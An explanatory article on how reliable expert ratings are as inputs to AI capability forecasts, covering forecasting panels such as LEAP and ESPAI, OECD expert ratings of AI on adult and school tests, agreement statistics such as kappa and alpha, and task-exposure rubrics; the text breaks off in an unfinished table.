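# How reliable expert ratings are as inputs to AI capability forecasts

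## What expert ratings are and how their reliability is tested

An expert rating is a number or category that a knowledgeable person assigns by judgment, such as a capability level for an AI system, a score for how much of an occupation AI could take over, or the probability of some future result. Forecasters of AI progress rely on such ratings because they can't measure many of the quantities they care about. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, gives the share of problems a system solves, but no benchmark exists for doing all of a surgeon's work or for what AI will be able to do in 2040. In averages and trend lines, expert judgments look much like measurements. Statisticians use "reliability" to mean the consistency of ratings, but people who use forecasts usually mean more broadly that a number is safe to base conclusions on.

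A forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems shows where forecasters rely on judgment. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of them by 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters (people selected for a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) took part. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave 2%, 40% and 80%, and explained his numbers in an interview, the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

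The 2% came almost entirely from the question's rules, which count a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians, all of which anyone can check. The 40% and the 80% rest on evidence that is harder to check. Mayland noted that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, and that the problems had stood for about a century on average. He did not know whether scores on mathematics benchmarks bear on problems that demand very long thought. He was most influenced by a remark that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The forecast therefore depended largely on how far to believe Hassabis. For 2030, the median expert on the panel said 20.4% and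 the median superforecaster 20.5%, about half of Mayland's figure. He guessed that they had given the remark less weight or the Clay rules more.

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven problems, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Both proofs exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Under the Clay rules neither can count before late 2028, so Mayland's 2% for 2027 will very probably score well, even though AI had solved or helped to solve two of the problems before that year began.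 Mayland made a good forecast of when the Clay Institute would recognize a solution, but it would have been badly misleading as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability, through no error of Mayland's.

### Four kinds of rating

Mayland's numbers are the most familiar kind of rating, the probability or date of a future result. Three other kinds are also used in forecasts, but less visibly.

A rating of present capability places today's systems on a scale, such as a level from 1 to 5 or a fraction of the way to human performance. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues turned such fractions into dates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it, then extended that pace into the future, ignoring any acceleration. The median projection was 19 years. Small differences in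 these judgments can change a projection by years. If a researcher with five years in a field said it had covered 20% of the distance in that time, the remaining 80% would take another 20 years at the same pace. An answer of 15% would give 28 years and 25% would give 15, yet few people could justify choosing one of these percentages over the others.

Capability ratings also determine how some forecasts resolve. LEAP, for example, asks when more than half of its panel members will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, so anyone who answers is predicting a later rating.

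Automation ratings assess whether AI could perform tasks people do at work, or speed them up. The rater reads a description of a task, such as reconciling an account or fitting a pipe, and rates it using a rubric (the written rules for assigning a score). Economists combine the ratings for all the tasks in an occupation into an exposure score. Raters usually rely on the description alone, without watching an AI system attempt the task.

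The remaining kind of rating is an estimate of how long a task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses a system's ability as a time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the system completes with a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the 80% horizon as 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, after METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. When human times are estimated rather than measured, errors in the estimates also affect the horizon. If the estimators put every task at 1.5 times its true length, the horizon is overstated by the same factor. LEAP's members were forecasting this horizon, so their probabilities depended on the task durations used to calculate it.

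### Who gives the forecasts

Three projects supply most of the forecasts that later sections examine.

The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a survey of researchers who have recently published in leading AI venues. The first round was in 2016. In the summer of 2022, 738 people responded, and in October 2023, 2,778 did.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

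LEAP has questioned the same people about once a month since June 2025. The panel has 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

ESPAI asked each researcher to judge only four of 39 tasks, to keep the survey short, and paid no bonus for accuracy. LEAP offered prizes for accuracy, and its median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, while its median superforecaster spent 90. People who respond to a survey are not always typical of those invited. In LEAP, 28% of expert respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave those respondents less weight to match the invited group, the aggregate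 results hardly changed.

### Four tests

A rating can pass or fail each of four separate tests: whether other people give the same rating, whether the same person gives it again, whether it stays the same when the question is reworded, and whether it matches the facts or the eventual outcome.

Agreement between raters is the easiest aspect of reliability to misread, because published forecasts are usually group medians, which don't show whether individuals agreed. On the Millennium Prize question, the expert and superforecaster medians for 2030 were 0.1 percentage points apart. For 2040, however, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Researchers may not realize how widely their forecasts vary. In the preprint of the ESPAI paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report asking 671 respondents how much they differed from the typical AI researcher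 on when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Only 10% of the respondents said they differed "a lot", though the dates respondents gave ranged very widely.

Experts can disagree for several reasons, some of which have little to do with AI. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that a badly defined question may leave "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". Even careful designers have this problem. LEAP's team had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because so many respondents had misread it.

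Stability is hard to test because a person who changes an answer may have learned something. LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Answers were on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as the credit card and level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, which is a wide margin given that one level separates the credit card from electricity. Another 15% rose by more than a level, and 11% fell by more than a level. The falls are perhaps more telling, because average forecasts rose over those months, by 0.20 of a level among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, so a shared response to the news cannot explain them. Some of the people whose forecasts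 fell may have had good private reasons, and some may simply have answered differently on a different day. To separate the two, a researcher would have to ask again after a few weeks, when respondents have forgotten their first answer and little has changed in AI.

A rating that is stable under one wording may still change under another. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the two wordings at random, so the gap is not explained by differences in who answered.

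Each kind of rating needs a different test of accuracy. Researchers can check a capability level by testing the system, a duration by timing people at the task, and an automation score by having an AI system try the work. Checking probabilities requires many outcomes, because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Almost no such outcomes exist yet for AGI forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

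In the XPT, raters agreed and were wrong. Its participants forecast in 2022 when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. The superforecasters were chosen for their forecasting record and the experts for their knowledge of the subject, yet both groups thought it improbable. One surprise is weak evidence about anyone's judgment, but both groups also gave less than even odds to the scores that language models went on to reach on three other benchmarks. The four results are far from independent, since the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. Still, a researcher who had checked only whether the two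 groups agreed would have found no sign of a problem in 2022.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers can compute agreement on the day the ratings come in, whereas accuracy may take years, and this is one reason why agreement statistics are so common. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same rating:

percent agreement = items rated alike ÷ all items

Its weakness shows when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each review the same 100 tasks and mark 15 as automatable, but only 5 tasks are on both lists.

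| | Rater B: automatable | Rater B: not automatable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: automatable** | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Rater A: not automatable** | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 75 = 80 tasks, or 80%, which sounds respectable. Yet two people who each marked 15 tasks at random, without reading them, would agree on most of the list as well, because both would leave most tasks unmarked. The chance that both say "automatable" is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the chance that both say "not automatable" is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Together that makes 0.745. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, expresses how much of the available room above chance the raters have used:

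kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.055 ÷ 0.255, or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This low figure is consistent with the ratings themselves, since the other rater confirms only a third of the 15 tasks that one rater calls automatable.

Kappa depends on how often raters use each category, which matters for trends. If the two raters again agree on 80 tasks but each now marks 50 as automatable, chance agreement drops to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.6. As AI improves and raters mark more tasks as automatable, kappa can therefore rise from year to year while percent agreement stays the same. That rise would not mean the raters had become more careful. A study that reports kappa should also report how often each rater used each category.

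Cohen's kappa is made for two raters who judge the same items, and in its basic form every mismatch counts equally, so that levels 3 and 4 on a five-level scale are as far apart as levels 1 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha drops both restrictions:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same item, with each item weighted by the number of ratings it received. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two ratings in the whole data set, regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to count a difference. For plain categories, a match counts 0 and a mismatch counts 1. For numbers, the difference is usually squared, so a gap of four levels counts 16. In the invented example, observed disagreement is 0.20. Of the 200 ratings, 30 are "automatable" and 170 are "not automatable", so two ratings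 drawn at random differ with probability 0.256, which is the expected disagreement. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.256, again about 0.22. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80.

Alpha can also be calculated when data are missing, as they are by design in a survey like ESPAI, where each respondent estimates only four tasks and each task gets about 250 estimates. The choice of distance measure matters a good deal, because some respondents put a milestone a few years off and others a century or more. With squared distances in years, a handful of very late answers could dominate the result, so ranks or logarithms would be safer.

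When people state a range instead of a single number, the analyst also has to separate disagreement from doubt. Murphy and colleagues fitted a distribution to each LEAP expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, pooled the distributions, and divided up the variance of the pool:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Across all the questions of this type, 51% of the variation came from differences between experts and 49% from the experts' own uncertainty. The 51% is not comparable to alpha, because it would fall if every expert became less sure, even if their central answers stayed just as far apart.

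### What averaging can and cannot repair

Low agreement between individuals does not make a panel useless, because individual errors partly cancel in an average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters from r, the reliability of a single one:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Each rating can be treated as the sum of a part common to all raters and an error specific to one rater. The reliability of a single rater, r, is the common part's share of the total variance. Averaging the ratings of k people leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the errors by k. If r = 0.5, the common part and a single rater's error have equal variance, so averaging two raters gives a reliability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 0.67, and averaging five gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1/5) = 0.83. Reaching 0.9 takes nine raters. Reliability also limits accuracy, because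 ratings cannot correlate with the truth more strongly than the square root of their reliability, which is 0.71 for a single rater and 0.91 for the average of five.

The part of a rating that the formula treats as "common to all raters" includes any mistakes they share, so adding raters does not remove them. Suppose survey answers are centered on a date ten years too late for a milestone, with a standard deviation of 20 years. The average of four answers has a random error of about 10 years. With 1,714 answers, the number given to ESPAI's HLMI question in 2023, the random error falls to about half a year, but the average is still ten years late and now has a very narrow confidence interval. Grace and colleagues similarly warn that the band around the 2023 forecast in their chart is thinner than the one for 2022 because more people answered, not because individual predictions had converged.

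Murphy and colleagues note that the usual case for the wisdom of crowds assumes independent and unbiased judgments. AI experts read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so their judgments are at best partly independent. Sometimes the survey itself also influences all respondents in the same way. When LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, every respondent saw a historical baseline of 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 2% baseline lowered the answers, it did so across the whole panel, and recruiting more experts who saw the same baseline would not have corrected the bias.

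## Expert ratings of what AI can do today

Experts disagree a great deal about what AI can do today, and because these ratings involve no prediction, different views of the future can't explain the disagreement. In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at three AI conferences what share of all paid human tasks AI could feasibly automate at that time. The median answer in their *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) was 21.5%, but the answers varied widely. Each respondent had to decide what counts as a single task, how to weigh rare tasks against common ones, and how much money and engineering "feasibly" allows. Two people who agreed about the technology could easily answer 10% and 40%. Nobody can check such answers, because nobody tried the AI systems of 2018 on every kind of paid work.

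Having experts rate one specific problem at a time should remove much of this vagueness. The largest attempt to do this used questions from existing tests.

### Rating AI on school and adult tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs two large international tests. PIAAC, the Survey of Adult Skills, gives adults everyday reading and arithmetic problems, such as finding a fact in a newspaper article or working out a travel claim. PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Between 2016 and 2022 the OECD asked several groups of computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from these tests. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) covers PIAAC, and its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) adds the science questions from PISA.

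| Round | Questions | Experts | Answers offered | Contact between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Adult literacy and numeracy | 11 | Yes, Maybe, No | Two-day meeting |
| 2021 | 57 literacy, 56 numeracy | 11, including 6 from 2016 | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100%, Don't know | Online survey, then a four-hour discussion |
| September 2022 | The same 56 numeracy questions | 4 specialists in mathematical reasoning | As in 2021 | Online survey, then a discussion |
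| 2022, core group | 20 school science questions | 12 | As in 2021 | Online survey, then a discussion |
| 2022, larger group | The same 20 science questions | 33 | Any value from 0% to 100% | None |

In 2021 the OECD asked 11 experts to rate a hypothetical AI system, since nobody had built one for these tests. It told them to assume that a research team had $1 million and one year to adapt existing techniques. Each expert gave a percentage for their confidence that AI could do the task, with 0% meaning a firm no and 50% meaning "maybe". Before the discussion, each expert received a sheet comparing their ratings with the group average. They could change their ratings after the discussion, but none of them did.

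The OECD scored AI by treating the experts' answers to each question as votes. It counted 0% and 25% as no, 75% and 100% as yes, and left out "maybe" and "don't know". By this method, AI could answer 80% of the literacy questions and 66% of the numeracy questions. The omitted answers made up 20% of all literacy ratings and 12% of numeracy ratings. When the OECD instead counted each "maybe" as half a yes and gave hesitant answers less weight, the scores rose to 83% for literacy and 73% for numeracy.

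Agreement depended far more on the subject. At least two-thirds of the experts who took a side agreed on 48 of the 57 literacy questions, but on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions. With less weight on the tentative 25% and 75% answers, those counts fell to 30 for literacy and 3 for numeracy.

On the average numeracy question, the larger side had 62% of the votes. About 13 experts took a side on each question, and if 13 people voted by tossing coins, the larger side would have 61% on average. In literacy, the larger side had 78%, well above the 63% or so expected from coin tosses. The numeracy experts weren't guessing, though. Five of the 15 said no to almost everything, with average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four said yes to almost everything, with averages between 80% and 100%. The OECD acknowledges that a single vote often decided whether AI "passed" a question, so one or two more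 optimists on the panel could have raised AI's numeracy score considerably.

These experts were also unusually confident. In the first numeracy round of the follow-up, uncertain answers made up at least a fifth of the ratings on only 18% of questions, compared with 39% to 54% in the other rounds. This round also had the most disagreement, so a researcher who used the raters' confidence to judge the quality of their ratings would have ranked it too highly.

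### Why the numeracy raters split

Most of the disagreement came from different readings of the task. One numeracy question showed a salesperson's logbook and asked how much the company owed for the last trip, which takes one multiplication and one addition. Some experts pictured a program trained on many similar tables and rated AI highly. Others gave low ratings because they thought AI should get credit only if the same system could also handle the maps, graphs and pictures elsewhere in the test. The OECD had asked for one system per subject, but some experts judged each question separately. In discussion, the two groups agreed that engineers could build narrow programs for the test questions and that general mathematical ability was out of reach at the time.

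A question can also require skills that its designers took for granted. One numeracy question asked people to count the bottles in a photograph of a package. Counting is trivial for a computer, but the packaging hid parts of many bottles. In 2016 the experts gave AI its lowest rating on this question, and that rating reflected its ability to interpret images rather than to count. Such cases help explain why, in the later round, the experts expected AI to answer 67% of the questions that people find easiest but 75% of those one level harder.

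The OECD rewrote the instructions for the four specialists who rated numeracy in September 2022. It defined the skills more fully, supplied nine example questions, and asked each expert to describe a system that could take the whole test before rating it. With these changes, all four understood the task the same way, but their average ratings still had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. That was down from 35 in the first round but well above the 14.5 to 17.3 points in literacy and science.

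The specialists differed on the threshold for "can do", although they held much the same view of the technology and its prospects. The question was about present capabilities, but the instructions allowed for a year of development, so answering it could involve a forecast. Three specialists gave middling to high ratings because research on mathematical reasoning had moved quickly in the preceding months and they thought a one-year project begun then would probably succeed. The fourth gave low ratings based on what existing techniques could do, but agreed that AI would probably reach the required standard within a year.

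An individual's threshold can also change. Vasile Rus, a language-processing researcher, gave AI an average numeracy rating of 70% in 2016 and 2% in 2021. He explained that in 2021 he had assumed a more general system. Partly because of shifts like this, the group's numeracy score for AI fell by 14 percentage points over the five years, although the discussion suggested that AI's ability had changed little.

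The effect of experts' differing knowledge of current systems is harder to isolate. The OECD points out that no expert can know every application and every recent result, so it gave the group a mailing list and encouraged members to share what they knew. In literacy the experts could use familiar benchmarks with similar problems, but the numeracy questions resembled little that AI researchers worked on before 2021. The overall scores from specialists in mathematical reasoning were close to those from the generalists, and the largest reported gap, on questions of the second difficulty level, was 12 percentage points. Since specialists would be expected to correct the generalists' mistakes, this suggests that ignorance was a smaller problem in numeracy than unclear instructions. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only four specialists and they also worked from the new instructions.

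### Larger groups and a check against GPT

In the school science study, the OECD tested whether a bigger panel would do better. It contacted 189 computer scientists, of whom 63 expressed interest and 33 finished the survey. Payment played a strong part in recruiting them. They were less confident in AI than the core group at every level of difficulty, and the gap widened as the questions got harder.

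| Difficulty of science question | Core group (12) | Larger group (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 73% |
| Medium | 62% | 53% |
| Hard | 56% | 45% |

The OECD regarded these results as similar and decided that small groups of familiar experts were enough, given the cost of recruiting large ones. That is defensible, but the comparison can't show what the extra people contributed, because the core experts had also seen the questions in advance, discussed them, and used a different answer scale. An 11-point gap on hard questions could come from any of these differences.

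The science study also allowed ratings of AI to be compared with an actual system's performance, which is rare in this field. Researchers gave 16 of the 20 questions to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI language model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which had come out shortly before the experts made their ratings. It answered 12 correctly. The experts' average rating was above 50% for 11 of those 12 and 47% for the other. The experts had also rated two of the four questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong as more likely solvable than not, at 55% and 62%.

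The OECD concluded that experts can correctly assess current AI. Their ratings fall on the right side of 50% for 13 of the 16 questions, and the other three are close to 50%. But assuming that GPT-3.5 could answer every question would have given the right result for 12. Corrected for chance, agreement between the ratings and the model's results is a kappa of about 0.45, and with so few questions, one different answer would change it noticeably. The ratings and results are also not fully comparable, because the experts were rating a system that developers had adapted to the test, and GPT-3.5 had not been adapted. However, the questions had been public for years, so its training data may have included some of them.

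Results for other subjects offer a rougher check. According to an OECD commentary republished by EdCentral, the GPT model of March 2022 answered 65% of a set of PISA science tasks and its successor a year later answered 85%. In mathematics the figures were 28% and 46%. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* puts GPT-3.5's reading score at 73%.

| Subject | Experts' rating of AI | GPT on PISA, 2022 model | GPT on PISA, March 2023 |
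|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 80% of adult literacy questions | 73% | – |
| Science | 61% average confidence | 65% | 85% |
| Mathematics | 66% of adult numeracy questions | 28% | 46% |

The adult and school tests differ, so the 38-point gap in mathematics is only a rough measure of the experts' error. Still, the ratings were close to GPT's scores in the two subjects where the experts mostly agreed, and far off in the one where they were split. Strong disagreement therefore seems to be a useful warning, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the forecasters in the previous section agreed about the Mathematical Olympiad and were wrong.

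GPT's scores also rose by 18 to 20 points within a year, more than the gap between the OECD's two science panels at any level of difficulty. The date of a rating of present capability can therefore matter as much as the choice of experts.

### The OECD's capability levels

After these studies, the OECD stopped relying mainly on experts' answers to test questions and began combining judgment with direct results from AI systems. It released a trial version of the resulting AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025. They rate AI on a five-level scale for each of nine human abilities. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

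The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI at level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and a combined category of knowledge, learning and memory. It rates AI at level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, metacognition and critical thinking (roughly, monitoring and questioning one's own understanding), manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. All nine ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024.

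A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped develop the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the group used whatever evidence it could find, including benchmarks, competitions and analyses of individual systems. Social interaction and creativity have few formal tests, unlike language and vision, which have decades of them, so experts filled the gaps. They also estimated the difficulty of the upper levels, for which good tests often don't exist. Two abilities can therefore be placed at the same level based on very different evidence.

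The threshold problem from the numeracy study also arises here, because the rules are worded inconsistently. The overview requires a system to show "most aspects" of a level consistently and reliably, while the chapter on methods says "all aspects". For language, the experts thought that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, met most of the description of level 3 but reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn as they went along. They therefore reach level 3 under the "most" rule but would stay at level 2 under the "all" rule.

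Each level also describes the best system for that ability, so different levels may describe different systems. AI is at level 3 in creativity because of AlphaZero, a 2017 program that taught itself to play board games in surprising ways, but the experts placed language models at level 2. A reader who takes the nine levels as a profile of one machine would credit it with a combination of abilities that no single system had.

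The OECD concedes that many researchers may disagree with its levels, and that the clustering at 2 and 3 results from how it built the scales, with past achievements at the bottom and unsolved problems at the top. The summary table gives one level per ability without showing how individual opinions varied, so readers cannot tell from it whether the experts were nearly unanimous on vision, say, and divided on problem solving.

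The November 2024 date is now a serious limitation. For problem solving, the experts considered a preview of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and judged it too unreliable for level 3. Eight months later, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and by the end of 2026 AI had produced the proofs described in the previous section. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026 and regular updates after that. It also planned to launch an expert panel in 2026, with monthly surveys about abilities that public benchmarks don't cover. The panel is modeled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, which publishes each member's answer and stated confidence. If the OECD also publishes individual answers, readers will be able to see where the experts disagree, which they can't see from a single level.

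### Expert ratings of work tasks

Unlike test questions, work tasks usually don't have correct answers, and experts often see only a one-line description such as "analyze credit data and financial statements to determine the degree of risk involved". In the Stanford University study *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 52 AI experts to rate 844 such tasks from 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The experts used five-point scales to rate how far current AI agents (systems that plan and carry out a series of steps using software tools) could automate each task and how much human involvement it would still need, from none to continuous.

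All 52 experts had research or development experience, but 25 were doctoral students, and the team recruited them by word of mouth. At least two experts rated each task independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.539 for capability and 0.511 for human involvement, both well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

Independent agreement may have been even lower, because when the ratings of a task spread too far, the team arranged additional reviews to bring their standard deviation down to 1 or less. Two ratings one level apart meet this condition, and two ratings three levels apart do not. Two ratings two levels apart have a standard deviation of 1 under the population formula and 1.4 under the sample formula, so whether they pass depends on which formula the team used.

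An invented example shows how much such a rule can affect alpha. Suppose two experts rate 100 tasks, agreeing on 50 and differing by one level on 30, two levels on 15 and three levels on 5. The average squared difference is (30 × 1 + 15 × 4 + 5 × 9) ÷ 100 = 1.35. If two ratings drawn at random from the whole set have an average squared difference of 3, alpha is 1 − 1.35 ÷ 3 = 0.55. If reviews then reduce the 20 widest gaps to one level each, the average squared difference falls to 0.50 and alpha rises to 0.83, even though the experts' initial ratings have not changed.

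Shao and colleagues do not report whether they calculated alpha before or after the reviews. If they calculated it before, 0.539 fairly describes how well AI experts agree when they work alone. If they calculated it after, the team had already removed the widest gaps between ratings, and two new experts would probably agree less. The reviews also could not correct a wrong rating that both experts gave, because matching ratings did not trigger a review.

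Averaging helps somewhat. If we take 0.539 as the reliability of a single expert, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.70 for the average of two. That is adequate for comparing large groups of tasks, where individual errors tend to cancel, but it only weakly supports claims about any particular task, especially one that scores near the cut-off between "automatable" and "not automatable".

Shao and colleagues also surveyed 1,500 people who do these jobs. On the scale of human involvement, the workers and the AI experts chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks, and the workers generally chose higher levels. Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' answers as the amount of involvement workers want. However, they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a question about what AI can do. Some of the gap may therefore be a disagreement about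 capability, since the experts may never have done the work and the workers may have seen little of what AI can do.

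## Ratings of which tasks and jobs AI can automate

The 844 tasks in the Stanford study are a small sample of the work people do. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists about 19,000 tasks in roughly a thousand occupations, far too many for a panel of AI researchers to rate carefully. Economists who want a score for every job have therefore used statistical models and hired annotators, and since 2023 they have also used AI models to rate the tasks. The resulting exposure scores are used in studies of pay and hiring and in government employment projections.

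### From task labels to a score for an occupation

To make an exposure score for an occupation, researchers write a rubric, have raters use it to label each task, convert the labels to numbers, and average them, usually giving some tasks more weight than others. Suppose an occupation has six tasks. Raters label a task E1 if an AI model can speed it up greatly on its own, E2 if the model would need additional software to do so, and E0 otherwise. Core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones.

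| Task | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Core task 1 | 0.2 | E1 |
| Core task 2 | 0.2 | E2 |
| Core task 3 | 0.2 | E2 |
| Core task 4 | 0.2 | E0 |
| Supplemental task 1 | 0.1 | E1 |
| Supplemental task 2 | 0.1 | E0 |

The occupation scores 0.3 if E2 tasks count for nothing, 0.5 if they count half, and 0.7 if they count in full. Besides the labels, the score depends on judgments that don't look like ratings. Whoever wrote the rubric had to judge how large a speed-up matters, and the analyst had to judge how much credit to give software that may not exist yet. Task weights also involve judgment. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) points out that some researchers use O*NET's division into core and supplemental tasks, some calculate time shares from how often workers say they do each task, and others ask Claude to estimate the time.

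### Hand-labeled jobs and crowd-rated abilities

The best-known early estimate rated whole occupations rather than individual tasks. In *The Future of Employment* (2017), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, with help from machine-learning researchers. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from O*NET's descriptions of what each job requires, and used it to give all 702 occupations in their data a probability of automation. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk.

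Critics objected to the labels more than to the statistics. The model could extend the labelers' opinions to other jobs but could not correct them, so a mistake about one kind of job would spread to every job with a similar description. Giving each occupation a single label also assumes that everyone in it does the same work. When Melanie Arntz and colleagues modeled automation from the tasks that individual workers reported, they put the share of American jobs at high risk at about 9%. Both estimates cover the same technology and nearly the same years, and most of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to rate.

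Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked applications of AI, such as image recognition, to the human abilities listed in O*NET, then weighted each ability by its importance in a job. Their first version, from 2018, tied measured advances in AI to these abilities. Their 2021 index uses crowd-sourced ratings, rather than AI experts' judgments, of how closely each application relates to each ability. Statistics Denmark applied a version for language models to the Danish labor market and found that legal professionals were the most exposed to AI and painters the least, which is plausible.

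The 2021 index covers 774 occupations, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the scores are standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score therefore shows only how an occupation compares with the others. The index can't measure AI progress, however good the ratings are, because the scores would stay the same if every AI application became twice as relevant to every ability.

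### The rubric behind most current scores

Most recent research uses a rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Raters use it to judge whether a large language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for a task, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. A task is E1, or directly exposed, if a worker could save that much time with ChatGPT or OpenAI's similar Playground tool. It is E2 if the model alone could not save that much time but software built on top of it could. All other tasks are E0. Raters recorded tasks that depend on image systems separately, and the team merged them with E2 for its analysis.

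Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it because annotators would find it easy to interpret. Applying it is still hard, because a rater must imagine how long the task takes with AI and without it. Two raters who expect time savings of 45% and 55% nearly agree, but the first will label the task E0 and the second will label it E1.

The human raters knew a lot about language models but much less about the jobs they were rating. Eloundou and colleagues themselves labeled the activities that clearly needed physical strength or dexterity, and had the rest labeled by annotators who had previously reviewed the outputs of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that the annotators did not come from a diverse range of occupations and may have misjudged unfamiliar work.

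The annotators also rated many general activities without knowing which occupations they belonged to. For example, O*NET lists both cashing checks at a casino and sending confirmation emails as an online merchant under "execute sales or other financial transactions". A casino cashier does this work in person and the merchant does it entirely on a computer, so no single label suits both. The team collected extra labels for specific tasks where the disagreement was large.

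GPT-4 then rated every task paired with its occupation. The team compared GPT-4's labels with the human labels in three ways, each giving E2 a different weight.

| Measure | Same rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| E1 only | 80.8% | 0.223 |
| E1 plus half of E2 | 65.6% | 0.591 |
| E1 plus all of E2 | 82.1% | 0.654 |

For direct exposure (E1), humans and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.22. Agreement could be high despite the low correlation because both rarely used the E1 label. Humans gave it to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%. With those shares, that level of agreement is possible only if few tasks got the label from both, as a reconstruction for 1,000 tasks shows.

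| | GPT-4: E1 | GPT-4: not E1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
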